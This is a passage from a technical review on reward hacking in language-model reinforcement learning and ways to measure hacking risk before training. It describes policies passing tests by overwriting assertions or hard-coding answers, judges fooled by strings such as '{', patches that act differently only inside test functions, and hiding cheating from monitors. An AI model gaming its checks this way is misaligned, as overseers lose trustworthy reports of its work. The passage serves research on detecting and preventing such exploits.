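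Later work extended these curves in two directions. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits the methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move when its proxy was trained on M comparisons. In their model, the achievable gain grows like

√min(ln M, KL)

so the useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40% if it were exactly proportional to √(ln M). The fit was good, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did almost as well. They selected among outputs of a fixed policy and did not train one.

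A more accurate judge isn't always a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on verdicts from judges that compared two stories at a time. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 achieved with an untrained version of the judge. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive.

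### Errors with heavy tails

In the simplest model of a bad proxy, optimising the proxy never lowers the expected true value. Suppose the proxy equals the true value V plus an independent error, and both V and the error are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected V then rises linearly with the proxy score, with slope Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error)). The slope is less than 1 because part of each increase in the proxy score comes from the error.

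*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much this depends on the bell curve. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares two kinds of error when V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first error follows the same bell curve, and the second follows a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the chance of an error larger than t falls roughly like 1/t³.

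| Proxy score of the selected outputs | Expected V, bell-curve error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The earlier essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains this intuitively. On a bell curve, each further step from the average is much rarer than the last, so a very high total most likely combines a high V with a high error. If the error has a heavy tail, a very high total most likely comes from one enormous error alone, so selecting harder produces larger errors and leaves V near its average.

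A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the starting policy produces errors larger than t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy produces them with probability 1/t. The average proxy reward rises by more than 1 for any large t, yet the KL divergence falls from 0.37 nats at t = 10 to 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.01 at t = 1,000. The new policy can raise the average by 100 with a divergence of 0.003 nats by producing errors larger than a million once in 10,000 outputs. The other 9,999 outputs are as good as before, so V hardly changes. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5 nats, and raising it by 100 would require at least 5,000.

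This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Under the starting policy, an error larger than a million would occur once in 10^18 outputs, so a training run would almost certainly never sample one to reinforce. Kwa and colleagues also found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When they searched for inputs that one of these models overrated, using the best one in 1% of outputs would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting policy.

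The result also depends more on whether a score is bounded than on whether it is holistic. A grade from 1 to 10 or a pass-or-fail verdict is bounded, so its error cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, but the error of a sum can if the sum includes an unbounded part, such as a trading agent's profit.

If the errors of ordinary reward models have light tails, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on V. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of V and makes errors only on outputs whose V is within one standard deviation of average. Nearly all of the highest proxy scores then belong to outputs in that range. Even selecting very hard for a high proxy score therefore leaves V within about one standard deviation of its average, although the errors follow a bell curve, which has light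 tails.

### Tests as a plateau with loopholes

A pass-or-fail test gives most attempts at a hard problem a score of 0. Its landscape is a wide plateau with a few points at height 1, some of which are correct solutions and some loopholes. In the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, for example, a policy could pass by overwriting the test's assertions or by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. The plateau has no slope to follow, so the outcome depends on which passing points the policy happens to hit.

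Suppose a policy solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000 and finds a loophole in one out of 100, and both score 1. A group of 16 attempts contains a loophole 15% of the time and a real solution 1.6% of the time. Even if training multiplied the probability of every passing program by the same factor, ten in eleven passing programs would use the loophole after training. Plain policy gradient widens the gap because its update to each output is proportional to that output's current probability.

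When the test is a judge model, the height of a loophole also varies, because the judge accepts it only some of the time. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:". The untrained model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so they first fine-tuned it to produce 14 such patterns at different rates.

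In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. The most accepted pattern spread first in only six of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only two. So training amplifies the loophole that earns reward most often at the start, which is the reward-times-variation rule applied to rare behaviours.

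All of this exploitation happened on hard problems. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.7, but if six pass, each has only 0.6. On an easy problem, answers that use the loophole compete with many correct answers that earn the same reward.

In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first loophole. Once most outputs in a group use the first loophole, the group's average score is close to that loophole's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate still has a positive advantage on average. In another run, the policy had already stopped producing the better-accepted pattern, and the first loophole stayed.

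### Twenty-six kinds of exploit

Models can differ in whether they exploit the same loopholes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed test, and a secure test checks whether the program works. The easiest exploit is to put a particular string in a comment. In a much harder one, the test computes the expected outputs from the same inputs that it passes to the program, so the program can change the inputs to cases it can answer. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

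EleutherAI, a research group, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The group tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. Unless the prompt told the models to look for hacks, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed tests' reward and the secure test's reward grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. The gap overstates the hacking, since some of it came from faulty programs that were not hacks but still passed the flawed tests.

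The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35% of the problems when asked to find hacks. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited under 5%.

The tests were the same for both models, so no statistic of the reward alone could explain the difference. Ability couldn't explain it either, since both models did equally well when asked. The models differed in how readily their hacking carried over to new problems. EleutherAI suspects that this also explains Qwen's slow progress in reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the group had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning.

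### When several outputs tie for best

Pass-or-fail tests also create ties for the highest score. A program that solves the task and one that special-cases the tests both score 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies what happens when such a reward changes slightly.

A small change to the reward can change the best policy completely, even though the best achievable total reward changes smoothly. If no single reward changes by more than ε, the best total changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But suppose a valid derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation both score 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.001 for brevity. If the guess is shorter, the only optimal policy is to guess every time. To stay optimal, a policy that had split its probability evenly among m tied outputs has to move (m − 1)/m of it to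 the one the bonus favors, however small the bonus is.

Xu calls a policy that exploits an incomplete reward in this way a "clever slacker". The same jump can be useful, because a designer can break ties in favour of good behaviour with a small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for rambling. The jump also makes patches risky, because if a monitor penalises open cheating, the new optimum may be cheating that the monitor cannot detect. Xu interprets several reported cases of hidden deception this way.

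The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a training run may stop long before it reaches one. But GRPO makes the cliff more relevant than it looks. If seven answers in a group score 1 and the eighth scores 1.001, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same if it were the only success among seven failures, because GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation. (Trainers usually add a small constant to the divisor, which weakens this effect for the smallest differences.)

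Xu proves that the jump disappears if the policy is also rewarded for entropy, meaning for varying its choices. With an entropy weight of 0.1 and a single choice to make, a bonus of 0.001 changes the odds between two tied outputs by only 1%. But the entropy reward also makes the policy sometimes choose worse outputs, and this stability doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with an entropy reward overoptimised quickly at higher learning rates, while well-tuned training with a KL constraint stayed stable. Unlike an entropy reward, which favours variety in general, a KL constraint keeps the policy near behaviour that the designers have already seen.

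### What one score protects and what it hides

A single score can reflect how qualities interact. A judge that reads a whole medical answer can mark it down because padding buries the emergency advice, even though every sentence would earn its point on a checklist. A test of a whole program can fail it when two routines work separately but not together. Adding up separate verdicts loses this information unless someone writes a criterion for each interaction. A single score is only as reliable as the judge or test that produces it, because a judge that is free to weigh the whole answer can also reward "{" as a correct answer.

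With a single overall score, the designer cannot see which dimension is raising the reward. The reward model that gave weights of 0.43 to perceived quality and 0.29 to length is an example. If a policy loses half a standard deviation of quality and gains one and a half of length, its score rises by about 0.2, which looks like improvement on a training chart. If the parts were scored separately, the chart would at least show length rising and quality falling, although the policy would have the same incentive.

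Designers can measure a dimension without rewarding it. Lyu and colleagues ran detectors for all 14 patterns and a hidden answer checker throughout training, but used only the judge's single verdict as the reward.

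## Measuring the ruggedness of a reward

The third claim of the original hypothesis was that landscape statistics measured before training reveal the risk of hacking. The modeller chooses K in the NK model, but a designer who uses a judge's grade as the reward has to estimate the interactions from scored outputs. Biologists have several statistics for this, and the GraphFLA toolkit in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) computes a set of them.

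### Random walks

One statistic needs only a random walk. Start anywhere, make random single changes whether or not they help, and record the scores R₁, R₂ and so on. With m as the mean score, the *autocorrelation* after t steps is

ρ(t) = average of (Rₖ − m)(Rₖ₊ₜ − m) / variance of the scores

The correlation between neighbours' scores is close to 1 when neighbours score alike and 0 when their scores are unrelated. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) used 20,000 walks of 35 steps per setting on model landscapes, where scoring takes almost no computation. Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, had to run a simulated control task for every score and used 10 walks of 50 steps.

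In the NK model, changing one choice redraws K + 1 of the N contributions on average, so the correlation between neighbouring scores is 1 − (K + 1)/N. With N = 20 and K = 4 this is 0.75. (That is an average over random landscapes. Subtracting each landscape's own mean lowers it to about 0.74.)

A low autocorrelation doesn't prove that choices interact. On a purely additive landscape with N choices, the autocorrelation after one step is 1 − 2/N, so an additive reward with only eight choices also gives 0.75. The autocorrelation also doesn't determine the number of peaks, as the block and random patterns showed.

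The same walk gives the *neutrality rate*, the share of steps that leave the score almost unchanged. Debnath and Roy Choudhury set the threshold for "almost unchanged" at 1% of the observed range of scores. Suppose a test passes 1% of programs, scattered at random. About 98% of steps leave the score unchanged, yet the autocorrelation is zero because whether a program passes is independent of whether its neighbour does. The landscape is therefore both mostly flat by its neutrality rate and maximally rugged by its autocorrelation. Neither statistic can distinguish programs that pass by solving the task from those that pass through a loophole.

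### Combinations of choices

One can estimate the *share of sign epistasis* by picking an option and two choices at random, scoring all four combinations of those choices, and checking whether either change helps or harms depending on the other. The share is the fraction of many such samples in which this happens. It is zero on an additive landscape and two-thirds on a fully random one. It excludes magnitude epistasis, where one change alters the size of another's effect but not its direction, and it counts a reversal of 0.001 points the same as one of 0.5.

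The *roughness-to-slope ratio* does depend on size. Fit the closest additive reward by least squares:

R ≈ a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N

The slope s is the average absolute value of a₁ to a_N, and the roughness r is the root-mean-square error of the fit. The ratio r/s is zero for an additive reward. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (Szendro, Schenk and colleagues, 2012) reports an average ratio of about 2.4 for random scores on four choices.

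The r/s ratio depends on the scale of the scores. When Szendro and colleagues fitted an additive model to raw measurements of antibiotic resistance, the errors were systematic, and taking logarithms removed the pattern. Logarithms preserve the order of the options, so an adaptive walk that only compares scores would behave the same way on either scale. A reward can therefore have a high r/s because of how the judge spaces its grades, even if the landscape has no valleys.

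The *variance by order of interaction* separates the effects of single choices from those of pairs, triples and so on. If each choice is coded as −1 or +1, R can be written as a sum with one term for each possible group of choices. The share for order n is the sum of squared coefficients for groups of n choices, divided by the sum for all groups. In the NK model, the variance of each contribution is spread evenly over the 2^(K+1) − 1 groups that can be formed from its K + 1 choices. With K = 4, single choices account for only 16% of the variance, pairs for 32% and triples for 32%, even though neighbouring scores have a correlation of about 0.74.

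An exact calculation requires scoring every combination, or about a million answers for 20 choices. A regression on a sample needs fewer scored answers, but *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis* finds that such fits tend to underestimate high scores. The shares also don't show the direction of effects, and they can hide a single dimension that interacts with all the others. *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites* addresses the last problem by calculating interaction statistics separately for different subsets of choices.

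### Two statistics by hand

The interacting reward in the earlier coding example gave 0 to a program that did neither thing, 0.6 for solving the task, 0.8 for special-casing the tests and 0.2 for both. These four scores are enough to calculate r/s and the variance shares:

1. Programs that solve the task average 0.4, and so do programs that don't. The additive effect of solving is 0.
2. Programs that special-case average 0.5, and the others 0.3. The additive effect of special-casing is 0.2, so s = (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1.
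3. The additive fit predicts 0.3 without special-casing and 0.5 with it. Each prediction is wrong by 0.3, so r = 0.3 and r/s = 3.
4. The predictions have a variance of 0.01 and the errors a variance of 0.09. Single choices account for 10% of the total and the interaction for 90%.

The swapped reward, which assigns 0.8 to solving and 0.6 to special-casing, gives the same results. The additive reward has r/s = 0 and no interaction variance.

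### Distance from the best option

The *fitness–distance correlation* measures whether scores rise towards the best option:

correlation between R and −(distance to the best option)

Since the best option is usually unknown, the best one in the sample takes its place. Debnath and Roy Choudhury checked the statistic on NK landscapes with 16 choices, using five landscapes for each K:

| K | Fitness–distance correlation |
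|---|---|
| 0 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.113 |
| 8 | 0.036 |
| 12 | 0.028 |

The correlation ranks the settings in the right order but barely separates the two most rugged ones. Its absolute value also depends on the method. If distance is the number of choices that differ from the true peak, an additive landscape with uniform contributions should give about 0.8. In a pole-balancing task, the correlation fell from 0.50 with 50 samples to 0.30 with 1,000, because the best option in the larger samples was better and lay further from the rest. Designers who compare two rewards this way need the same sample size for both.

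Biologists disagree about how much the choice of statistic matters. Szendro and colleagues compared ten measured landscapes and found that most statistics ranked them similarly, with the number of peaks and r/s giving identical rankings. *Replaying the Tape of Life* argues that no single number can capture roughness, and uses four. It also compares each landscape with copies whose scores have been shuffled. This baseline is easy to apply to a reward by randomly reassigning the same grades among the same answers and recalculating the statistics.

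### What counts as one step in a text

All of these statistics except the fitness–distance correlation depend on what counts as a single change, which can be defined in several ways for text. A single change could be editing an answer so that it meets one more criterion, rewording a sentence, or changing the prompt and letting the policy write a new answer.

Measured ruggedness depends on what counts as one step. An additive rubric has an r/s of zero if one step means meeting or failing one criterion, but it can be rugged if one step means rewriting a sentence. Larger steps make a landscape look rougher. *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes* derives the NK correlation from the chance that a contribution stays the same after several simultaneous changes. With N = 20 and K = 4, the correlation is 0.75 after one change, 0.55 after two and 0.19 after five.

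A designer can compare kinds of step by measuring roughness around a single output. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* measures it as the root-mean-square difference between an option's score and its neighbours' scores, calculated separately for point mutations and for inversions, which reverse a stretch of the string. A designer could likewise take one medical answer, collect 20 rewordings and 20 versions with a fact added or removed, and compare the roughness of the two sets.

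Another method needs no record of individual changes. *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution* lets random mutations accumulate in a population and measures how fast the population's mean fitness falls back to the landscape's average. For text, this would mean repeatedly rewording a set of good answers and plotting their average grade.

Measured ruggedness also depends on how the changes were selected. In Szendro and colleagues' comparison, r/s was 0.12 and 0.29 for two sets of mutations from across the genome that were beneficial together, but 1.18 and 1.30 for two sets of harmful ones. *Effects of ascertainment and library size on epistasis in fitness landscapes* gives a theoretical explanation for part of this difference, which is that samples of beneficial mutations inflate the share of variance credited to low-order interactions. Edits collected from a successful training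 run would probably make a reward look smoother than random edits would.

### Noise that looks like ruggedness

Many judge models can give the same answer different grades if they grade it more than once. If a judge grades each answer only once, an otherwise additive reward gains an independent random term for each answer. The result is the *Rough Mount Fuji* model. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes how biologists use this model to generate landscapes of adjustable ruggedness.

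Suppose two edits each add 0.1 to an answer's grade, whether or not the other is made, and each grading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a designer grades all four combinations once, each edit has a 36% chance of seeming to help in one case and harm in the other, depending on whether the other edit is present. On a fully random landscape, the chance is 50%. Averaging 16 gradings of each answer reduces the 36% to about 0.5%.

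Autocorrelation has the same problem. An additive reward with 20 choices has a one-step autocorrelation of 0.90. If grading noise makes up 18% of the variance, this falls to 0.74, the same as for an NK landscape with K = 4. Longer walks can distinguish the two, because noise lowers the correlation once, while interactions lower it further at every step. After five steps, the autocorrelation is 0.48 for the noisy additive reward and 0.27 for the NK landscape.

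Grading some answers twice is simpler. Half the average squared difference between the two grades estimates the variance of the noise, which the designer can subtract. This removes only errors that change from one grading to the next, not a consistent bias that a policy could exploit.

*How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, warns that measurement error exaggerates ruggedness, while sparse sampling tends to hide peaks and make the landscape look smoother. But *Ecological landscapes guide the assembly of optimal microbial communities* estimated ruggedness well from as little as 0.1% of all species combinations, even with measurement noise. For 20 yes-or-no choices, 0.1% is about 1,000 answers.

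### Measurements on language-model search

Researchers have started to measure such landscapes for language models, though published work covers searches over prompts and programs, not training rewards. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of improving a model's prompt: random variations guided by past errors, a genetic algorithm, and a team of agents that wrote code to diagnose the errors. It represented each prompt by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and studied how accuracy changed with the distance between prompts.

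Plain autocorrelation failed here. It subtracts one overall mean, but the prompts formed clusters by strategy, and each strategy had its own typical accuracy. The result was spurious negative correlations. Zhu and colleagues used a *semivariogram* instead, a tool from geology that works with differences between pairs:

γ(d) = ½ × average of (Aᵢ − Aⱼ)² over pairs of prompts at distance d

Here Aᵢ is the accuracy with prompt i. The fitted curve is γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a)). The constant c₀, the *nugget*, is the difference in accuracy that remains between almost identical prompts, and it is treated as measurement noise. The *range* a measures how far apart prompts can be and still have similar accuracy, so a short range means a rugged landscape.

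| Task | Prompts | Range | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, genetic | Accuracy, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85 | 0.17 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Operating apps | 58 | 0.18 | 78.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.66 | 77.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Two tasks were equally rugged, but a different search method did best on each, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't predict the best method. They think the type of error matters more. The evidence is weak, because the best method's lead in the app task amounts to one test item out of 168, and the analysis included only prompts that had ranked among the best during a search.

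In the second study, a step is a rewrite of a program by a language model. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models improve programs for six tasks, with up to 2,000 programs per run, and linked each program to the ones the model wrote from it. From plots of the scores, they describe the landscapes as rugged, with many local peaks of similar height. In the tasks that called for a practical method, such as planning delivery routes, about 80% of programs scored in the best fifth of the range. When the task was to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% scored far from the best.

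They also ran six models on the travelling salesman problem, with the same scoring. Programs written by DeepSeek-Chat had an average of 2.2 links to other programs, and those written by Qwen-Turbo had 4.8. These figures count links but don't measure how scores change along them, so they don't show which model's landscape was more rugged. They do show that the set of neighbours depends on the model. The measured ruggedness of a training reward therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward, and a designer would have to measure it again for a new policy.

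### A measure that includes the true value

Every formula so far contains only the proxy reward R, so none of them distinguishes the interacting reward from the swapped one. Szendro and colleagues' data include a similar pair from biology. Two research groups measured the same 32 combinations of five mutations in a gene for antibiotic resistance, one with the drug cefotaxime and the other with piperacillin plus an inhibitor. Mutations that raised resistance to one tended to lower resistance to the other, but the two landscapes were almost equally rugged, with an r/s of 0.42 and 0.38.

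To predict hacking, a designer needs to measure both scores on the same changes. For each reward dimension i, the *joint disagreement* is

Hᵢ = (changes to i that raise R and lower V) / (changes to i that raise R)

In the coding example, V is 0 for a program that does neither thing, 1 for solving the task, −0.5 for special-casing and 0.3 for both. The measure gives these results:

| Proxy reward | r/s | H, solving | H, special-casing | H, all changes |
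|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Interacting | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Swapped | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The additive reward is perfectly smooth, but every change to special-casing that raises it is a hack. A total over all changes would hide this, so each dimension needs its own count. It also helps to count each direction separately. Under the interacting reward, adding special cases is a hack that raises R only when the program doesn't solve the task, while removing them is an improvement that raises R only when the program does solve it.

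The plain count still can't distinguish the interacting reward from the swapped one. Weighting each change by how much it raises R separates them, giving 58% for the interacting reward and 42% for the swapped one. Sampling the changes from the policy's own answers would make the measure better reflect training.

In a simple baseline model, changes in R and V follow bell curves around zero and have correlation ρ. The expected share of single changes that hack is then arccos(ρ)/π, which is 50% when the changes are unrelated, 33% at a correlation of 0.5 and 14% at 0.9. The formula does not contain K, so ruggedness has no effect on this share under these assumptions.

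The measure requires a trusted score for V, such as an expert's verdict or a secure set of tests, but only on a small sample. The expert only has to say which of two versions is better. An edit that lowers R can be reversed to give one that raises it, so every pair is usable unless both versions have the same R. With 50 pairs per dimension and a true share of hacks of 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If none of the 50 is a hack, the true share is probably below 6%. Ten dimensions would take 500 comparisons, far fewer than the number of answers a training run samples. The edit test that accompanied the medical rubric experiments comes close to this measure.

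Errors in the trusted score distort the measured share of hacks. If 10% of the changes are hacks and the expert picks the wrong version 15% of the time, the measured share is 22%. A stronger judge that uses the training rubric is a poor substitute for an expert, because it shares the rubric's gaps.

Zhu and colleagues used a similar check when they applied their system to a mental-health chatbot. They optimised the share of users who returned the next day, and separately measured safety violations and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). One candidate prompt made the chatbot briefer and had acceptable retention, but sycophantic messages rose from 2.7% under the existing prompt to 13.8%. Their rules excluded the candidate, although no statistic calculated from retention alone would have given a reason to.

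Designers can calculate H only for dimensions they have thought of. Someone testing OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward might have edited answers for tone, accuracy and humour without adding a mention of goblins. To look for unknown dimensions, a designer could take pairs of the policy's answers that differ greatly in R, ask the expert to compare them, and study the pairs where the expert prefers the answer with the lower R.

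## Predicting reward hacking before training

Measuring joint disagreement requires a trusted judge of the true value. An easier check is to edit the untrained policy's own answers in ways that training might teach and record how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with its medical rubrics. That test is the closest published counterpart to a landscape probe of a training reward.

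### Editing answers and recording the reward

The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and made one change at a time. They named a checklist item without analysing it, named only its topic, recommended a needless high-risk test, or deleted the key recommendation. They also paraphrased each answer to measure how much the reward changes when the meaning stays the same. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

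| Edit | Sum of criteria | Same criteria, in groups | Same criteria, one score for the whole list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Dropping the key advice and naming one more item raises an answer's score by about 6 points under the sum. Grouping the same criteria removes the gain from naming items. But none of the four rewards penalises the missing advice much, and under ProRubric one extra named item offsets the penalty. This fits the training results, in which ProRubric reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

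The researchers ran the edits on seven medical rewards also used for training. Ranking the seven by how little credit they give for naming an item yields a correlation of 0.68 with appropriateness after training. Ranking them by how heavily they penalise the needless test yields 0.79. Both rankings put the plain sum last and ProRubric with the added appropriateness criterion first. The other five rewards ended within three points of one another, so their order may be noise.

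That is encouraging, but the researchers chose edits that mirror what trained policies do, so they already knew roughly what to look for. They also made each edit separately, which measures how steeply the reward rises in each direction but not how the edits interact. To measure ruggedness, they would need to make edits in pairs. Five kinds of edit give ten pairs, so this would take little extra work.

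The researchers then repeated two of the edits on 300 training prompts in each of four subjects. One edit named an item, and the other added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for. They also checked how often the edited answers still passed a criterion against unhelpful or repeated material, as a rough measure of the true value.

| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for added material | Change in pass rate from added material | Appropriateness after training on the sum |
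|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −25.0 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −31.9 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −33.6 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −37.5 | +16.0 |

Both edits correctly predict the largest loss in medicine, but they predict the losses in other subjects poorly. Naming an item raised the reward least in science, which had the second-largest loss. It left the reward unchanged for 195 of the 300 science prompts, because a mention cannot satisfy a criterion that requires a derivation. The researchers attribute the loss in science to the added material instead.

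That explanation doesn't work for writing. The writing rubrics strongly rewarded added material, which did more damage in writing than in any other subject, yet training improved the writing. The researchers had suggested that policies trained on writing integrate new material into the text instead of appending it. When they compared the two placements at equal length, the reward hardly changed (in medicine, +41.4 for appended material and +40.3 for integrated). They concluded that placement matters little, though only 12% to 36% of prompts allowed the comparison.

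Even if an edit hacks the reward, training may not teach it, because the policy may have better ways to raise the reward. The edit test did not measure how much honest improvement would raise the reward. The untrained model's writing had the lowest appropriateness of the four subjects, 38.9, so it may have had more room to improve.

### What the reward alone can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a method that uses only the reward cannot distinguish hacks from correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts 500 answers out of 1,000. Whether all 500 are correct or 100 of them are hacks, the checker returns the same verdicts, so training produces the same record, including the same parameters and gradients. An alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct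 answers.

The mirror-image coding rewards showed that ruggedness statistics alone cannot predict hacking, and the proof extends this result to every statistic of a pass-or-fail reward. To predict hacking, a designer has to add some information about which answers are right or what matters.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, add the designer's own priorities. Their *distortion index* for dimension i is

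Dᵢ = λ · rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ)

where rᵢ is the reward's weight on the dimension, wᵢ is the designer's true weight, and λ is how far the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to aims the model already has. Suppose the designer gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and length 0.1, while the reward gives them 0.7 and 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the index is 0.89 for accuracy and 2 for length, so it predicts too much effort on length.

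The prediction assumes that effort improves every dimension equally easily, which is rarely true of shortcuts. If the designer and the additive reward both gave equal weight to mentioning a side effect and judging it correctly, the index would be the same for both, although training pushes mentioning, the easier one, much more strongly. The index is also undefined for a dimension the designer doesn't value, such as mentions of goblins, because wᵢ is zero.

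The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies the idea using pairs of better and worse answers. For each dimension, it measures how strongly a reward model separates the better answers from the worse ones, and it flags dimensions where the separation is weak. If the test pairs omit honesty, the library gives honesty the maximum risk regardless of the reward model, so a warning may reflect a gap in the test set.

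*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses only the scores to estimate when drawing more answers in best-of-n sampling becomes risky. Its method is designed for scores that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper leaves open what happens when incorrect answers score higher on average, the case that matters most for reward hacking.

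### Testing the tests

A designer can also get the missing information by attacking the reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write patches that passed the tests for 49 software tasks without fixing the problem. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the reference fix on further inputs to compare their behaviour. One such patch changed its behaviour only inside two test functions.

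With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same in both cases, so the number of loopholes that can be found depends on the attacker.

An attacker told to cheat also differs from a policy in training. Rajan examined 873 answers that another project had selected as training data because they passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the task described, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training and cites a preregistered experiment in which leaky tests changed performance on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

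The equivalent check for a judge model is to measure its accuracy on the untrained policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of their reference judges on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. Training later produced far more false credit under GPT-4o-mini, as this check would suggest. But the researchers picked these two judges because they were the least and most accurate, so the result doesn't show that the check can distinguish between judges with closer accuracy.

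### Simulating the training run

None of these checks predicts when hacking will appear. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict this. They first recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. Collecting the data took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

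The policy earned 0.5 points if its program compiled and 3 more if the program passed either the full tests or a weaker check. In 305 of the runs, the prompt named a test function without showing it, and the weaker check ran whatever version of that function the policy wrote. In the other 20, the weaker check used only the examples printed in the prompt.

SimHack ignores the text of the programs and tracks only how often each problem gets a correct answer, a hack or something else. It works as follows:

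1. The untrained policy answers every problem many times, 1,024 times each in the main experiments. This gives the starting log-odds of a hack and of a correct answer, each compared with "something else".
2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random from their current probabilities.
3. It calculates each outcome's advantage as GRPO does.
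4. It updates the log-odds for all the problems, including those outside the batch.
5. It repeats this to the end of the run, and simulates 100 runs to get a range of onsets.

Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over several steps, the update is

new Δ = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

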